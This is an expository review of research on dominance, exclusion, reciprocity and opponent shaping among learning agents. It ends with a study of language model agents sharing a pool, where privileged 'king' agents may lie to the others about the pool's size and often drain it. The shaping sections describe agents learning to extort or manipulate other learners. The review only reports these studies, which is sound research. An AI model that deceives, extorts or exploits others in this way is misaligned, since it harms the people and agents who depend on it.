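The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a time-out lasted. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarce and time-outs were long. These differences appeared early and mostly persisted. When the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose. Where apples grew back faster than an agent could collect them, agents had no reason to fire.

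Leibo and colleagues call the length of the time-out the cost of conflict, but the time-out harms only the victim. A longer time-out makes attacking more attractive because the attacker gets more time alone with the apples. In the game of Chicken, by contrast, a clash hurts both players.

The researchers then matched peaceful agents from abundant worlds with aggressive agents from scarce ones and recorded the scores. Where the scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, not a game of Chicken. Two aggressive agents tended to alternate in tagging each other, so each got some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one got none. Yielding to an aggressive agent therefore scored worse than fighting back, so neither agent had a reason to become subordinate.

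A penalty for mutual aggression, which Gathering lacks, could change that. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 4 points for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Subtracting 2 points from each player for mutual defection would lower that payoff to −1 and turn the game into Chicken.

Agents also attacked more if they gave more weight to later rewards, because tagging a rival increases an agent's reward only afterwards. Agents with larger neural networks attacked more too, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In the researchers' other game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if they are close together when one of them catches the prey. Larger networks made agents hunt alone less often in this game, because coordinating was the harder skill. The effect of greater learning capacity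 on conflict therefore depends on the game.

### Twelve agents and a shared resource

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put 12 agents in a larger world where overharvesting does lasting damage. An apple's chance of growing back depends on how many others remain nearby:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step |
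|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

Once the agents strip a patch of all its apples, it stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent has a time-out beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's score, but the victim can't collect apples while removed, and the attacker spends time aiming.

Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures of how the group was doing:

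- **Efficiency** is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents collect the same number and 1/12 if one of the 12 takes everything.
- **Sustainability** is the average step at which agents collect their apples. Steady harvesting gives about 500, while steady harvesting that exhausts the apples halfway through gives about 250.
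- **Peace** is the average number of agents not in time-out. If each agent spends a quarter of the episode in time-out, it is 9.

For about 900 episodes, the agents harvested clumsily and apples stayed plentiful. Tagging brought no benefit, so the agents soon stopped. Then they became good enough at harvesting to strip the patches, and at the low point the group collected less than half as many apples as when it had acted randomly.

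Recovery began after about 1,500 episodes. Agents learned that tagging a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves, and they gradually began tagging when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell, while efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels. Because several agents were in time-out at any moment, fewer were harvesting and the apples could grow back.

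Later papers disagree about how to describe this last phase. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes agents adopting more sustainable harvesting strategies, while *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the recovery to agents excluding competitors rather than to voluntary restraint. The original experiment supports the second description. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

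The agents also fought more than was good for them as a group. Late in training, an agent with a tagging policy did better than one without, no matter how many others tagged. The only equilibrium was for everyone to tag, although average returns were highest when seven agents did not tag.

### Territories, walls and inequality

Exclusion can preserve a resource because it lets the owner benefit from its own restraint. Suppose that leaving one apple unpicked would let five more grow before the episode ends. An agent alone in the patch gives up one apple and gets five. If 12 agents share the patch equally, an agent that leaves the apple can expect less than half an apple in return, so it does better to pick it now. With these numbers, an agent gains from restraint only if fewer than five agents share the patch.

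Perolat and colleagues tested this by giving the beam to only one of the 12 agents. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it. The others generally depleted the rest of the map, and the armed agent collected more than they did.

When all 12 agents had the beam, returns were much more unequal where each region had a single entrance than where regions had several entrances or the map had no interior walls, because an agent could defend a region with one entrance. The first agent to learn how to do so could take most of the rewards for a long time.

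The early leader eventually lost this advantage when all four regions were equally productive, but the other agents never caught up when apples grew faster in one region. A plausible reason is that latecomers on the equal map could take over another region that was just as good. However, Perolat and colleagues chose which agent to follow based on its success in the first 1,000 episodes, so some later decline was likely anyway.

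A group can have a high total harvest and still be extremely unequal. In a similar game in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), the learning method with the highest total let one agent take about 560 of the group's 657 apples. A second method produced only 416 apples, but its poorest agent got 8, compared with less than 1 under the first method. Equality alone can be just as misleading, because agents can share a depleted resource equally. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) found high equality with every method it tried in a harvesting game, including two under which the total harvest rose to a peak and then fell well below it.

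### Why exclusion is not a pecking order

A subordinate hen can still eat once the hens above her have finished, while an excluded agent gets nothing from the patch. The agents in Gathering and the commons game could learn to defend a place, but not to keep a rank among individuals. Each saw itself in blue and every rival in red, so an agent in a group of 12 couldn't yield to one rival and challenge another. The agents also chose each action from the current view alone, with no memory of who had tagged them.

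The beam also removes a rival whether or not the rival yields, whereas a subordinate gives way by default. An agent without a beam that learned to stay out of another's territory would be more like a subordinate, but Perolat and colleagues measured how widely agents roamed, not which agents they avoided.

An excluded agent should be readier to revolt than a subordinate, because it has less to lose. In the earlier example of a growing subordinate, the order failed once the subordinate's reward from fighting exceeded the −2 it got by yielding. If the dominant agent took everything and yielding gave the subordinate −5, the order would fail once fighting gave it more than −5. Exclusion is therefore likely to last only where excluded agents can't easily fight their way back, for instance because one agent can defend the only entrance.

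### Repairing one another's stations

Agents that need each other have a reason to help even without a shared reward. Bakker, Everett and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity*, placed four agents along a supply chain. Each owns a station and earns 1 point for every item it processes there. After each item, the station has a 25 percent chance of breaking down, which stops everything behind it. Two agents have to repair it together, so the helper must leave its own station.

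In a typical run, the second agent learned to help the first, because items could reach it only through the first station. The first agent then learned to help in return, since the second could not use incoming items while its own station was broken. The third and fourth agents later formed a similar pair.

To check that this help was conditional, Bakker and colleagues replaced the third agent with one that had never learned to help. The fourth agent then stopped helping it. This is good evidence of reciprocity, but it doesn't show that the fourth agent remembered the replacement's failure to help. The fourth agent's own station stayed broken, and it may have learned only that fetching more items is pointless when its station is broken.

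Some changes that seemed helpful made the agents less cooperative. When stations could repair themselves, reciprocity fell and the group's reward did not rise significantly. The agents learned to help only if the station each one worked at varied between episodes. Placing the stations further apart lowered the group's reward but made the remaining help more reciprocal.

The shape of the chain could also produce inequality without any aggression. In one version, the chain split after the second station, so the last two agents were on separate branches and didn't depend on each other. The first two agents averaged 136 and 117 points, and the last two averaged 9.5 and 7.5. The first agent earned the most in every branching layout because all the others needed its station. This advantage was leverage rather than dominance, since no agent had to yield to the first in a contest.

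### Reputation

In a larger group, an agent may never again meet the one it helped. Cooperation can still pay through indirect reciprocity, in which third parties reward those with a good reputation. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, studied this with a donation game. One agent, the donor, can pay 1 point to give another 5 or 10. Everyone can see whether the recipient's reputation is good or bad. After each decision, a fixed social norm gives the donor a new reputation:

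| Norm | Refuses a bad agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Helps a good agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | good | bad | good only by error | good |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Image scoring | bad | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad | bad | good |

Under stern judging, a donor that helps a bad agent gains a good reputation only if observers misjudge it, which they do 1 percent of the time. A weakness of image scoring is that an agent damages its own reputation by refusing to help a known defector. When Smit and Santos used image scoring to judge interactions within a group, their analysis predicted that cooperation would collapse.

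The study divided 50 learning agents into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5, and let both norms and agents treat the two groups differently. Each simulation ran for 250,000 interactions and was repeated 50 times. Under stern judging, the agents came close to the high cooperation and fairness that the theory predicted. Several other norms that work in theory often failed because the agents never reached the cooperative equilibrium. When the benefits of cooperation were smaller, even stern judging depended on some agents being cooperative from the start.

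Agents can also cooperate at a high rate while excluding a minority. If the majority helped only its own members and the minority helped nobody, about 81 percent of all meetings would still end in a donation, but the minority would receive none. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), Smit and Santos found that agents often learned to cooperate in a way that benefited only the majority when stern judging applied within groups and image scoring applied between them.

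A bad reputation is easier to escape than a low rank. Under stern judging, an agent can restore its reputation by helping one good agent, without having to make anyone yield. Exclusion based on group membership is harder to escape because the agents in this model can't change groups.

### Choosing partners

Agents that choose their partners may be able to avoid defectors without punishing them. According to *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), recent experiments found that letting agents learn whom to play with was enough for cooperation to emerge.

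The payoffs of the standard prisoner's dilemma above show how this works. Suppose cooperators meet other cooperators with probability a, and defectors meet cooperators with probability b. Cooperating then earns 3a on average and defecting earns 4b + (1 − b), or 1 + 3b. Cooperating is better if

a − b > 1/3.

With random partners, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so defecting always earns more. If cooperators meet cooperators 80 percent of the time and defectors meet them only 20 percent of the time, cooperating earns 2.4 and defecting earns 1.6.

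Agents need information about possible partners to choose well, so an experiment that adds partner choice may also let agents recognize each other. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) notes that an earlier design gave agents implicit information about their opponents' identity only when they were choosing partners. If cooperation increases in such a design, either the choice or the information could be the cause.

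Partner choice could also undermine a pecking order. A subordinate in Chicken Coop gets −2 whenever it meets an agent above it, but the program assigns its opponents. If the subordinate could decline a meeting and get 0, it could avoid that loss without revolting.

### Alliances

Two weak agents could overthrow a strong one if each could rely on the other. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) shows that independent learners are bad at forming such alliances. In one of the paper's games, three players each choose between two actions. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the other two split the prize. If all three match, they share it equally.

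Suppose one of three players always makes the same choice. If the other two both switch to the opposite choice, they get half the prize each, instead of the third each they get by matching the first player. A player that switches alone gets nothing. If its partner switches with probability p, a player earns p/2 by switching and p/2 + (1 − p)/3 by staying. Staying is better unless the partner is certain to switch, and both learners ended up staying. A revolt that needs two agents could fail for the same reason.

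Hughes and colleagues found the same problem in a longer game. Three players start with five chips each and take turns either giving one of their own to another player or discarding it. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins. Two players that exchanged chips could share the win, but independent learners discarded everything and tied three ways. When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's actions, the copied learner began to give it chips. It could learn to reciprocate with a reliable partner, but the learners didn't become reliable partners for each other.

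Binding contracts solved this by making alliances possible. Two agents that could sign them formed an alliance and beat a third that couldn't. When all three could sign, no particular alliance lasted. The agents competed to be in the winning pair, and their rewards became more erratic during training.

In another version, agents could break a contract but lost a point for doing so. The researchers had to push agents into signing during training. Otherwise, agents that still acted randomly would often break contracts, and they would stop signing contracts before they had learned to keep them.

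### Taking turns

Young children can settle a repeated game of Chicken by taking turns. Grueneisen and Tomasello (2017), in *Children Coordinate in a Recurrent Social Dilemma by Taking Turns and Along Dominance Asymmetries*, tested 20 pairs of five-year-olds with toy trains that ran towards each other on one track. A child whose train swerved kept one marble, a child who went straight while the other swerved kept three, and both lost everything in a crash.

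Over 12 rounds, the average pair earned 41 marbles out of a possible 48, compared with 30 if they had chosen at random. Twelve pairs took turns more often than expected by chance, and eight of those had explicitly agreed to. In pairs that rarely took turns, the more dominant child earned more. In one pair, the dominant child went straight every time and the other always swerved.

Pairs that took more turns argued less but earned only slightly more, and the difference in earnings could have been due to chance. This agrees with the earlier calculation that turn-taking and dominance earn a pair the same total. It's less clear why some pairs took turns. The difference in dominance between the two children did not predict whether they took turns, although only 15 pairs had a clear dominant child.

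In *Taking turns or not?* (2016), Zeidler, Herrmann and colleagues gave 168 pairs of children a resource that they could share equally only by taking turns. Almost all the German pairs did so immediately, but among Samburu and Kikuyu children, one child usually monopolised the resource in the first trial. The children could talk to each other, and adults may have taught them to take turns. In *Chimpanzees monopolize and children take turns in a limited resource problem*, one chimpanzee in most pairs monopolised the only tool. Being able to remember past rounds is evidently not enough to make turn-taking likely.

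The alternating attacks in Gathering are a crude form of turn-taking, since each agent gets its turn by disabling the other. More peaceful turn-taking is easy to miss in group totals. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* includes a game in which three of five agents must hold a lever so that the other two can escape. The two that escape get 10 points each, and the other three lose 1 each. The group earns 17 points per episode whether the same two always escape or all five rotate and average 3.4 each, so a researcher has to follow each agent across episodes to tell fixed roles from turn-taking. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) proposes measures of alternation for repeated games.

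### What tips the outcome

These games differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can only suggest which conditions matter.

| Game | Best reply to aggression or refusal | Can agents tell others apart? | Memory of earlier events | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken Coop | Yield | Yes | Only through training | Pecking order |
| Gathering | Attack back | Only one rival | Only through training | Mutual attacks if apples are scarce |
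| Commons game | Attack back | No | Only through training | Exclusion, and territories if walls help |
| Supply chain | Stop helping | By station | Within an episode | Help between pairs |
| Donation game | Refuse to help, under stern judging | By reputation and group | Public reputations | Cooperation under some norms |
| Chip game | Discard chips | By seat | Within an episode | No alliances without contracts or a reliable partner |

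A pecking order formed only in the game where agents could recognise each other and yielding was the best reply to aggression. An experimenter could test whether both conditions matter by giving each agent in the commons game its own colour and penalising both agents when they attack each other. If the agents still fought over territory after either change alone but formed ranks after both, there would be much stronger evidence that both conditions matter.

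The evidence on scarcity is stronger because Leibo and colleagues varied only scarcity in their game. Scarcity also matters among language model agents. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that learning made them overload a shared resource more when it was scarce.

Agents that care more about future rewards can become either fairer or more aggressive. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that learners dividing money between them become fairer when they give more weight to past experience and future rewards. In Gathering, agents that cared more about future rewards attacked more. Such agents favour whichever behaviour brings more reward later, which may be maintaining a good relationship with a partner or removing a rival.

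Sharing rewards can help, but agents can also become less aggressive without it. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, agents with built-in altruistic and fairness preferences kept increasing their harvest throughout training, unlike the comparison groups. In *In Trust We Survive* (2026), each agent was rewarded only for what it collected. Even so, over 30 runs, agents with a mechanism for learning trust clashed less than agents without one and left the resource in better condition.

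## Learning agents facing newcomers, unequal abilities and strategic rivals

The dominance hierarchies in Chicken Coop formed among six agents that had equal abilities, met no outsiders and learned only from immediate rewards. A hierarchy that is stable under those conditions might not last if strangers joined, the agents' relative strengths changed or a rival planned ahead. Researchers have studied learning agents with unfamiliar partners, unequal abilities and strategic opponents, but seldom in groups that had already formed a hierarchy.

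### Strangers with other conventions

Untrained newcomers have no habits to give up, and in Chicken Coop they mostly adopted the dominance order of the experienced agents around them. An agent from another settled group brings its own convention, which may clash with the one its new group follows.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) counts two agents as compatible if they score well together. It paired every trained agent with every other and found that they fell into distinct clusters, with agents working well within their own cluster but not with agents from other clusters.

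Nobody seems to have merged two groups of learners that each had a settled pecking order, but Chicken Coop's payoffs allow a rough estimate of which agents would suffer. Suppose two groups of three meet, each with a linear order, and each agent presses against strangers as often as it did against its own companions. The top agent in each group then always presses, the middle one presses half the time and the bottom one never does. The table gives each agent's average payoff per meeting with a stranger.

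| Old rank | Against a top stranger | Against a middle stranger | Against a bottom stranger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −10 | −2.5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Middle | −6 | −1.75 | 2.5 | −1.75 |
| Bottom | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The former leaders do worst, because each now meets another agent that never yields. At least one of them has to learn a lower rank, as the parakeets had to when they returned to companions that no longer gave way.

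That could take a while. Both leaders would do better to back down, but an agent that presses in 99 percent of its meetings gets little experience of backing down. The first leader whose pressing rate falls below the 38 percent threshold calculated earlier becomes the subordinate.

An agent can avoid the clash by finding out what a stranger does before committing to a move. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for learning agents, includes a repeated game of Chicken against unfamiliar partners. Some partners always press and others always yield, and each collects at least five tokens of its chosen type before interacting. To score well, the tested agent must work out which kind of partner it has and do the opposite.

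In Chicken, however, an agent that adapts this way ends up subordinate to every stubborn stranger. *ConventionPlay* found a milder version of the problem in shared tasks. Ordinary agents often settled for the first convention that worked with an adaptable partner, even if the partner could also follow a better one. The study's own agent kept signalling the better convention when it detected that its partner could adapt. Both agents gain from such persistence in a shared task, but in Chicken the best convention for one agent is the worse equilibrium for the other. Persistence would then be a bid for dominance, and two persistent agents would keep clashing.

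### Abilities fixed from the start

Researchers who study unequal agents usually build in the inequality before training begins. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents in an apple-harvesting game like the commons game described earlier. In one version, five agents had a wider time-out beam. In another, five got 1.5 points per apple and the other five got 0.5.

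Without an added incentive to be fair, the agents in both versions fought a great deal. Those with the wider beam hit rivals more effectively. In the version with unequal rewards, the agents that got less per apple were more aggressive.

Demir and colleagues then penalised agents for unequal rewards. Under one such method, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the remaining apples to the others. The researchers attribute this to the heavy penalty for falling behind, though it could look like submission to an observer. Under a second method, the low-reward agents seemed to target the high-reward ones, since attacking them narrowed the gap in rewards. When the researchers compared each agent's rewards with its own possible range, the two types no longer differed in how often they were out of the game. The study compared two types of agent and did not measure whether any individual consistently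 yielded to another.

An extra ability can also hurt the agent that has it. Demir and colleagues gave one agent in a two-player game such an ability. Whenever it took a coin of its rival's colour, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps. Among selfish learners, the rival collected most of those coins and earned more than the agent with the ability.

Better information has similarly mixed effects. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, players that knew the payoffs from the start beat learners at Chicken but clashed indefinitely with each other. They also weighed losses more heavily than gains, as people tend to, so their advantage over ordinary learners may not come from information alone.

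### Speed of learning

Whether a faster learner becomes dominant depends on how both agents start. In a simple model, each update changes an agent's chance of pressing by a step size times pressing's current payoff advantage over yielding. With the usual payoffs, that advantage is 5 − 13q, where q is the opponent's chance of pressing. The fast learner below has a step size of 0.05 and the slow one 0.01.

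| Updates | Fast, slow (both start at 50%) | Fast, slow (both start at 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 20%, 20% |
| 1 | 43%, 49% | 32%, 22% |
| 2 | 36%, 48% | 42%, 23% |

If both agents start too aggressive, the fast learner backs down first. After two updates it is below the 38 percent threshold, so the slow learner gains by pressing more and becomes dominant. If both start timid, the fast learner increases its pressing faster and becomes dominant. Untrained agents typically press about half the time, which should favour the slow learner, but chance results during training could easily outweigh a small difference in speed. Demir and colleagues leave differences in learning ability to future work.

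### The missing test of changed strength

None of these experiments changes an agent's abilities after an order has formed. Doing so would test the theory of revolt directly, and it would be easy in Chicken Coop. Once six agents had settled into an order, an experimenter could raise the bottom agent's payoff from a clash with the agent just above it, first to −3 and then to −1. The threshold for revolt calculated earlier lies between these two values.

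If learners follow the theory, their relationship should survive the first change and reverse after the second. The time the reversal takes would also be informative, because an order that is no longer an equilibrium may persist only because the subordinate rarely tests it, which makes it slow to change rather than stable.

### LOLA

A subordinate might also overturn an order without becoming stronger, by changing what the dominant agent learns. This is opponent shaping. An ordinary "naive" learner treats its opponent's behaviour as fixed whenever it updates its own. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, that looks one learning step ahead:

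1. The agent predicts how a naive opponent would update its policy next.
2. It works out how a small change in its own policy would alter that update.
3. It then changes its policy to increase the reward it expects after the opponent's update.

For a single round of Chicken, we can write the rule out. Let p be the LOLA agent's chance of pressing, q its opponent's, δ the agent's own step size and η the opponent's. Then

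change in p = δ × [(5 − 13q) + 13η(2 + 13p)].

The first part is what a naive learner would use. The second is the shaping term, which is always positive because pressing more now teaches the opponent to press less. If both agents press half the time and η is 0.05, the first part is −1.5, so a naive learner would press less. The shaping term adds about 5.5, so the LOLA agent presses more, and a naive opponent learns to yield.

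The same rule works badly when both agents use LOLA, because each presses more to teach the other to yield. Even when both always press, the bracketed term is +1.75 for each, so neither backs down. The actual LOLA method works with repeated games and represents policies differently, but it turned out to have the same weakness.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, two naive learners averaged −1.99 each. Two LOLA agents did much better, averaging −1.04 each, mostly by copying each other's last move. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Foerster and colleagues also found that an agent gained nothing by assuming its opponent was using LOLA. This suggested that a pair of LOLA agents might be stable, but the researchers warned that a broader search could still find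 a way to exploit LOLA agents.

### M-FOS

Five years later, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found one. Their method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a game in which each move is a complete policy:

1. Both agents start with a policy and play an episode.
2. The opponent updates its policy using its own learning algorithm.
3. A second network, the meta-policy, looks at the two previous policies and chooses the M-FOS agent's next one.
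4. After 100 such updates, training adjusts the meta-policy to increase the total reward over all the episodes.

An M-FOS agent can therefore learn to take early losses that change the opponent's later behaviour, which a one-step method cannot plan for. It doesn't need access to the opponent's learning algorithm, although in the simple matrix games it is given the opponent's policy.

In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, a player gets 1 for pressing when the other yields, −1 for yielding when the other presses, 0 if both yield and −100 if both press.

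| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and naive | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| LOLA and naive | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 |
| Two LOLA agents | −85.96 | −85.96 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Either kind of shaper almost completely dominates a naive learner, but two LOLA agents clash in about 86 percent of rounds. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because they assume they can shape an opponent without having to adapt to being shaped themselves. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traced LOLA's failures to agents pushing ahead because they expected the other to respond.

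Two M-FOS agents clash in only about one round in 10,000. Lu and colleagues trained them against naive learners first, then gradually against copies of themselves. Their average score does not show whether they formed dominance relationships, though, because every outcome except a clash adds up to zero for the pair. Scores would be near zero if both agents yielded, if they took strict turns, or if a different agent won in each run.

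The outcome between M-FOS and LOLA depended on which committed first. LOLA played aggressively after a single update, while M-FOS had to start with a random policy and ended up subordinate. When M-FOS could also learn its opening policy, it won, scoring 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5.

### Shaping since 2025

Recent shapers need less access to their opponents. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained copies of a small language model to play repeated Chicken. In ten runs with two naive learners, each pair settled on one of the two unequal equilibria, and each player's score averaged 2 across the runs. A shaper that saw only the record of past play averaged 2.98 against a naive learner, which averaged 1.01. Early in training, the shaper yielded less and less until its opponent gave way.

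Part of this advantage could come from the shaper's slower learning. The opponent updated its policy after every episode, while the shaper updated only after every five, and in the illustration above the slower of two aggressive learners became dominant without any foresight. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that giving an ordinary learner a fuller record of past play was not enough to produce shaping. A useful further control would be a learner that updated as rarely as the shaper but optimized only for the current episode.

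Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used training to discover a learning rule that uses only an agent's own experience and payoffs. It had the best average score in tournaments covering five games, including Chicken, and also did best when paired with itself. The second result is weaker evidence that selfish shapers can get along, because when the agent trained with its own copies, Lee and colleagues credited each agent with the average of both agents' rewards. This objective favours mutual yielding in their version of Chicken, where two yielding agents get 3 each, while a dominant and a subordinate average 2.5.

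Mutual shaping can produce cooperation without such help, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could adapt to an opponent within a single 100-round episode. A new agent learned to extort one of these adaptable agents, getting it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extorters trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) had already derived this explanation of cooperation from the same game.

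This result may not carry over to pecking orders. The agents cooperated only if they trained against varied opponents and had to infer from play whom they were facing. When Weis and colleagues told the agents whom they were facing, they fell back into mutual defection. A pecking order needs agents that recognise one another. In Chicken, two agents that each try to extort the other also risk the repeated clashes that ruined LOLA's performance.

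### Sound equilibrium or short-sighted learners?

The orders in Chicken Coop are equilibria of the single-round game, and naive learners don't test them any further than that. The shaping experiments show that being an equilibrium gives an order little protection against a rival that plans over many updates. A shaper got its preferred equilibrium almost every time, whereas naive pairs could settle on either one.

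However, these shapers met their opponents before any relationship had formed, so they won dominance without having to overthrow a dominant agent. A further experiment by Garcia Segura and colleagues comes closest to testing an overthrow. The opponent initially pressed about three quarters of the time, and the shaper still won, by 2.95 to 1.05. A dominant agent that had learned over thousands of meetings to press nearly always would probably be harder to move.

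Foresight alone would not necessarily lead to revolt either. Each pair in Chicken Coop meets about 102 times between updates. By the earlier revolt calculation, a subordinate with a discount factor of 0.99 per meeting should fight for at most 62 meetings, even if it is sure to win eventually. By then, the dominant agent would not have updated even once. If the dominant agent needed 100 updates to give way, revolt would be worthwhile only for a subordinate with a discount factor above 0.9999. A dominant agent that learns slowly is therefore hard to shape, and even a far-sighted subordinate may be right to yield.

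A subordinate may also yield because it is wrong about the dominant agent and never finds out. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an equilibrium in which each agent responds as well as it can to its beliefs, which match everything it observes but can still be false about actions that nobody takes. A subordinate that never resists for long cannot observe how soon the dominant agent would give in.

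Short-sightedness is thus a likely reason the learners in Chicken Coop don't revolt, but it is unclear whether far-sighted ones would. Rachum and colleagues suggest adding LOLA or M-FOS to the game, so that an agent might act in ways that lead others to rank it higher. The most useful test would put one such agent, a shaper, at the bottom of a settled group of six and compare it with a naive learner in the same position. If only the shaper rose, the hierarchy would have depended on short-sighted subordinates; if both stayed at the bottom, it would look much more stable.

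The choice of shaping method would matter. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one that works with more than two agents. An agent using it favours actions that benefit others if its own recent actions turned out better than expected, and actions that harm others if its own turned out worse. A settled subordinate gets exactly the −2 it expects from yielding, so this method would hardly push it to revolt.

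## Dominance and deference among language model agents

Unlike the agents in Chicken Coop, which began with no notion of rank, an agent built on a large language model has already learned a lot about it. The model is a program trained on huge amounts of text, including many descriptions of bosses, sergeants and playground bullies.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that writes its prompts, carries out its actions and manages its memory. The model's weights usually stay fixed during an experiment. (The small models that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained to play Chicken were an exception.) Anything an agent learns about its rivals has to be in the text it receives, such as a log of past fights. Deleting the log would delete the lesson, and one sentence in a prompt can create a rank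 that no contest produced.

Agents may also defer because the situation resembles one in their training text. Anvesh Rao Vijjini, a computer scientist quoted in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, says that agents simply copy the dynamics of real conversations. An agent that does this may defer even when it gains nothing by doing so.

One language model agent can defer to another because the experimenter gave the other more power, because the other seems more competent, or because it lost earlier conflicts with the other. Only deference that results from conflict is dominance in Drews's sense, and few experiments with language models have tested for it.

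### A boss or a king over a shared pool

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, assigned power outright. In Borah's simulation, SovSim, four copies of one model share a renewable pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. Each agent takes a multiple of $3, normally up to $30.
2. It earns a third of what it took, plus a quarter of what all four left in the pool.
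3. The remainder doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses.

An agent that takes another $3 gains 1 point but loses 0.75 because less money remains. Each of the other agents also loses 0.75, so the group has a net loss of 2 points. The group can take $60 a round indefinitely, because the remaining $60 doubles, restoring the total to $120.

In the equal game, all four agents choose how much to take from the pool at the same time. In the second game, one agent is a boss, who moves last and sees what the others took but has the same $30 limit. In the third game, one agent is a king, who also moves last but can take everything that is left. In the fourth game, the king also tells the others the size of the pool before they choose, and can lie about it.

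Borah measured survival as the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds. Across eleven models, survival was on average 64.9 percent lower in the three unequal games than among equals. The drop was 34.5 percent under a boss, 72.7 percent under a king and 87.3 percent under a king that could lie. Individual models differed widely:

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King that can lie |
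|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is based on five runs, so 40 percent means that two pools survived. Borah also had the models always produce their most probable output, which makes repeated runs alike and therefore less informative than independent ones. For example, all five Llama runs under a king lasted exactly two rounds.

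The contrast within GPT-5 is too large to come from one unusual run, and the average greed of its leaders doesn't explain it. GPT-5's bosses took 37.3 percent of what the others had left, and its kings took 37.5 percent. But a king can empty the pool in a single round, which an average over several rounds doesn't show. The $30 limit prevents a boss from emptying the pool unless the others have already taken most of it.

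Most of the kings that ruined the pool probably also lowered their own scores. Suppose the three peasants take $15 each, leaving $75. A king that seizes all of it earns 25 points but ends the game, while a king that takes $15 earns 20 points and the pool is full again in the next round. If the peasants keep to $15, a king that also takes $15 until the last round and then seizes everything earns 245 points in total. In the surviving GPT-4o and o3 runs that Borah shows, the kings similarly took little until the final round and then took a large share.

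The failures don't seem to come from poor arithmetic. Borah tested six of the models separately on the skills the game requires. GPT-4o-mini always chose a sustainable amount when asked a single question, yet as a king it took 96 percent of the remaining pool. All six models scored at least 92 percent on questions that offered a choice between taking everything now and earning more over several rounds.

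SovSim is good evidence that unequal rights can destroy cooperation among copies of a model that cooperates well among equals. It can't show whether a dominance order would last, because the rules fix the king's position. The peasants can't talk, form an alliance or depose the king. They can resist only by taking $30 each before the king moves, which leaves the king $30 but also damages the pool they depend on. A king that takes everything left is more like the reinforcement learners that shut rivals out of an apple patch than like a hen that eats first.

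### Senior experts and junior trainees

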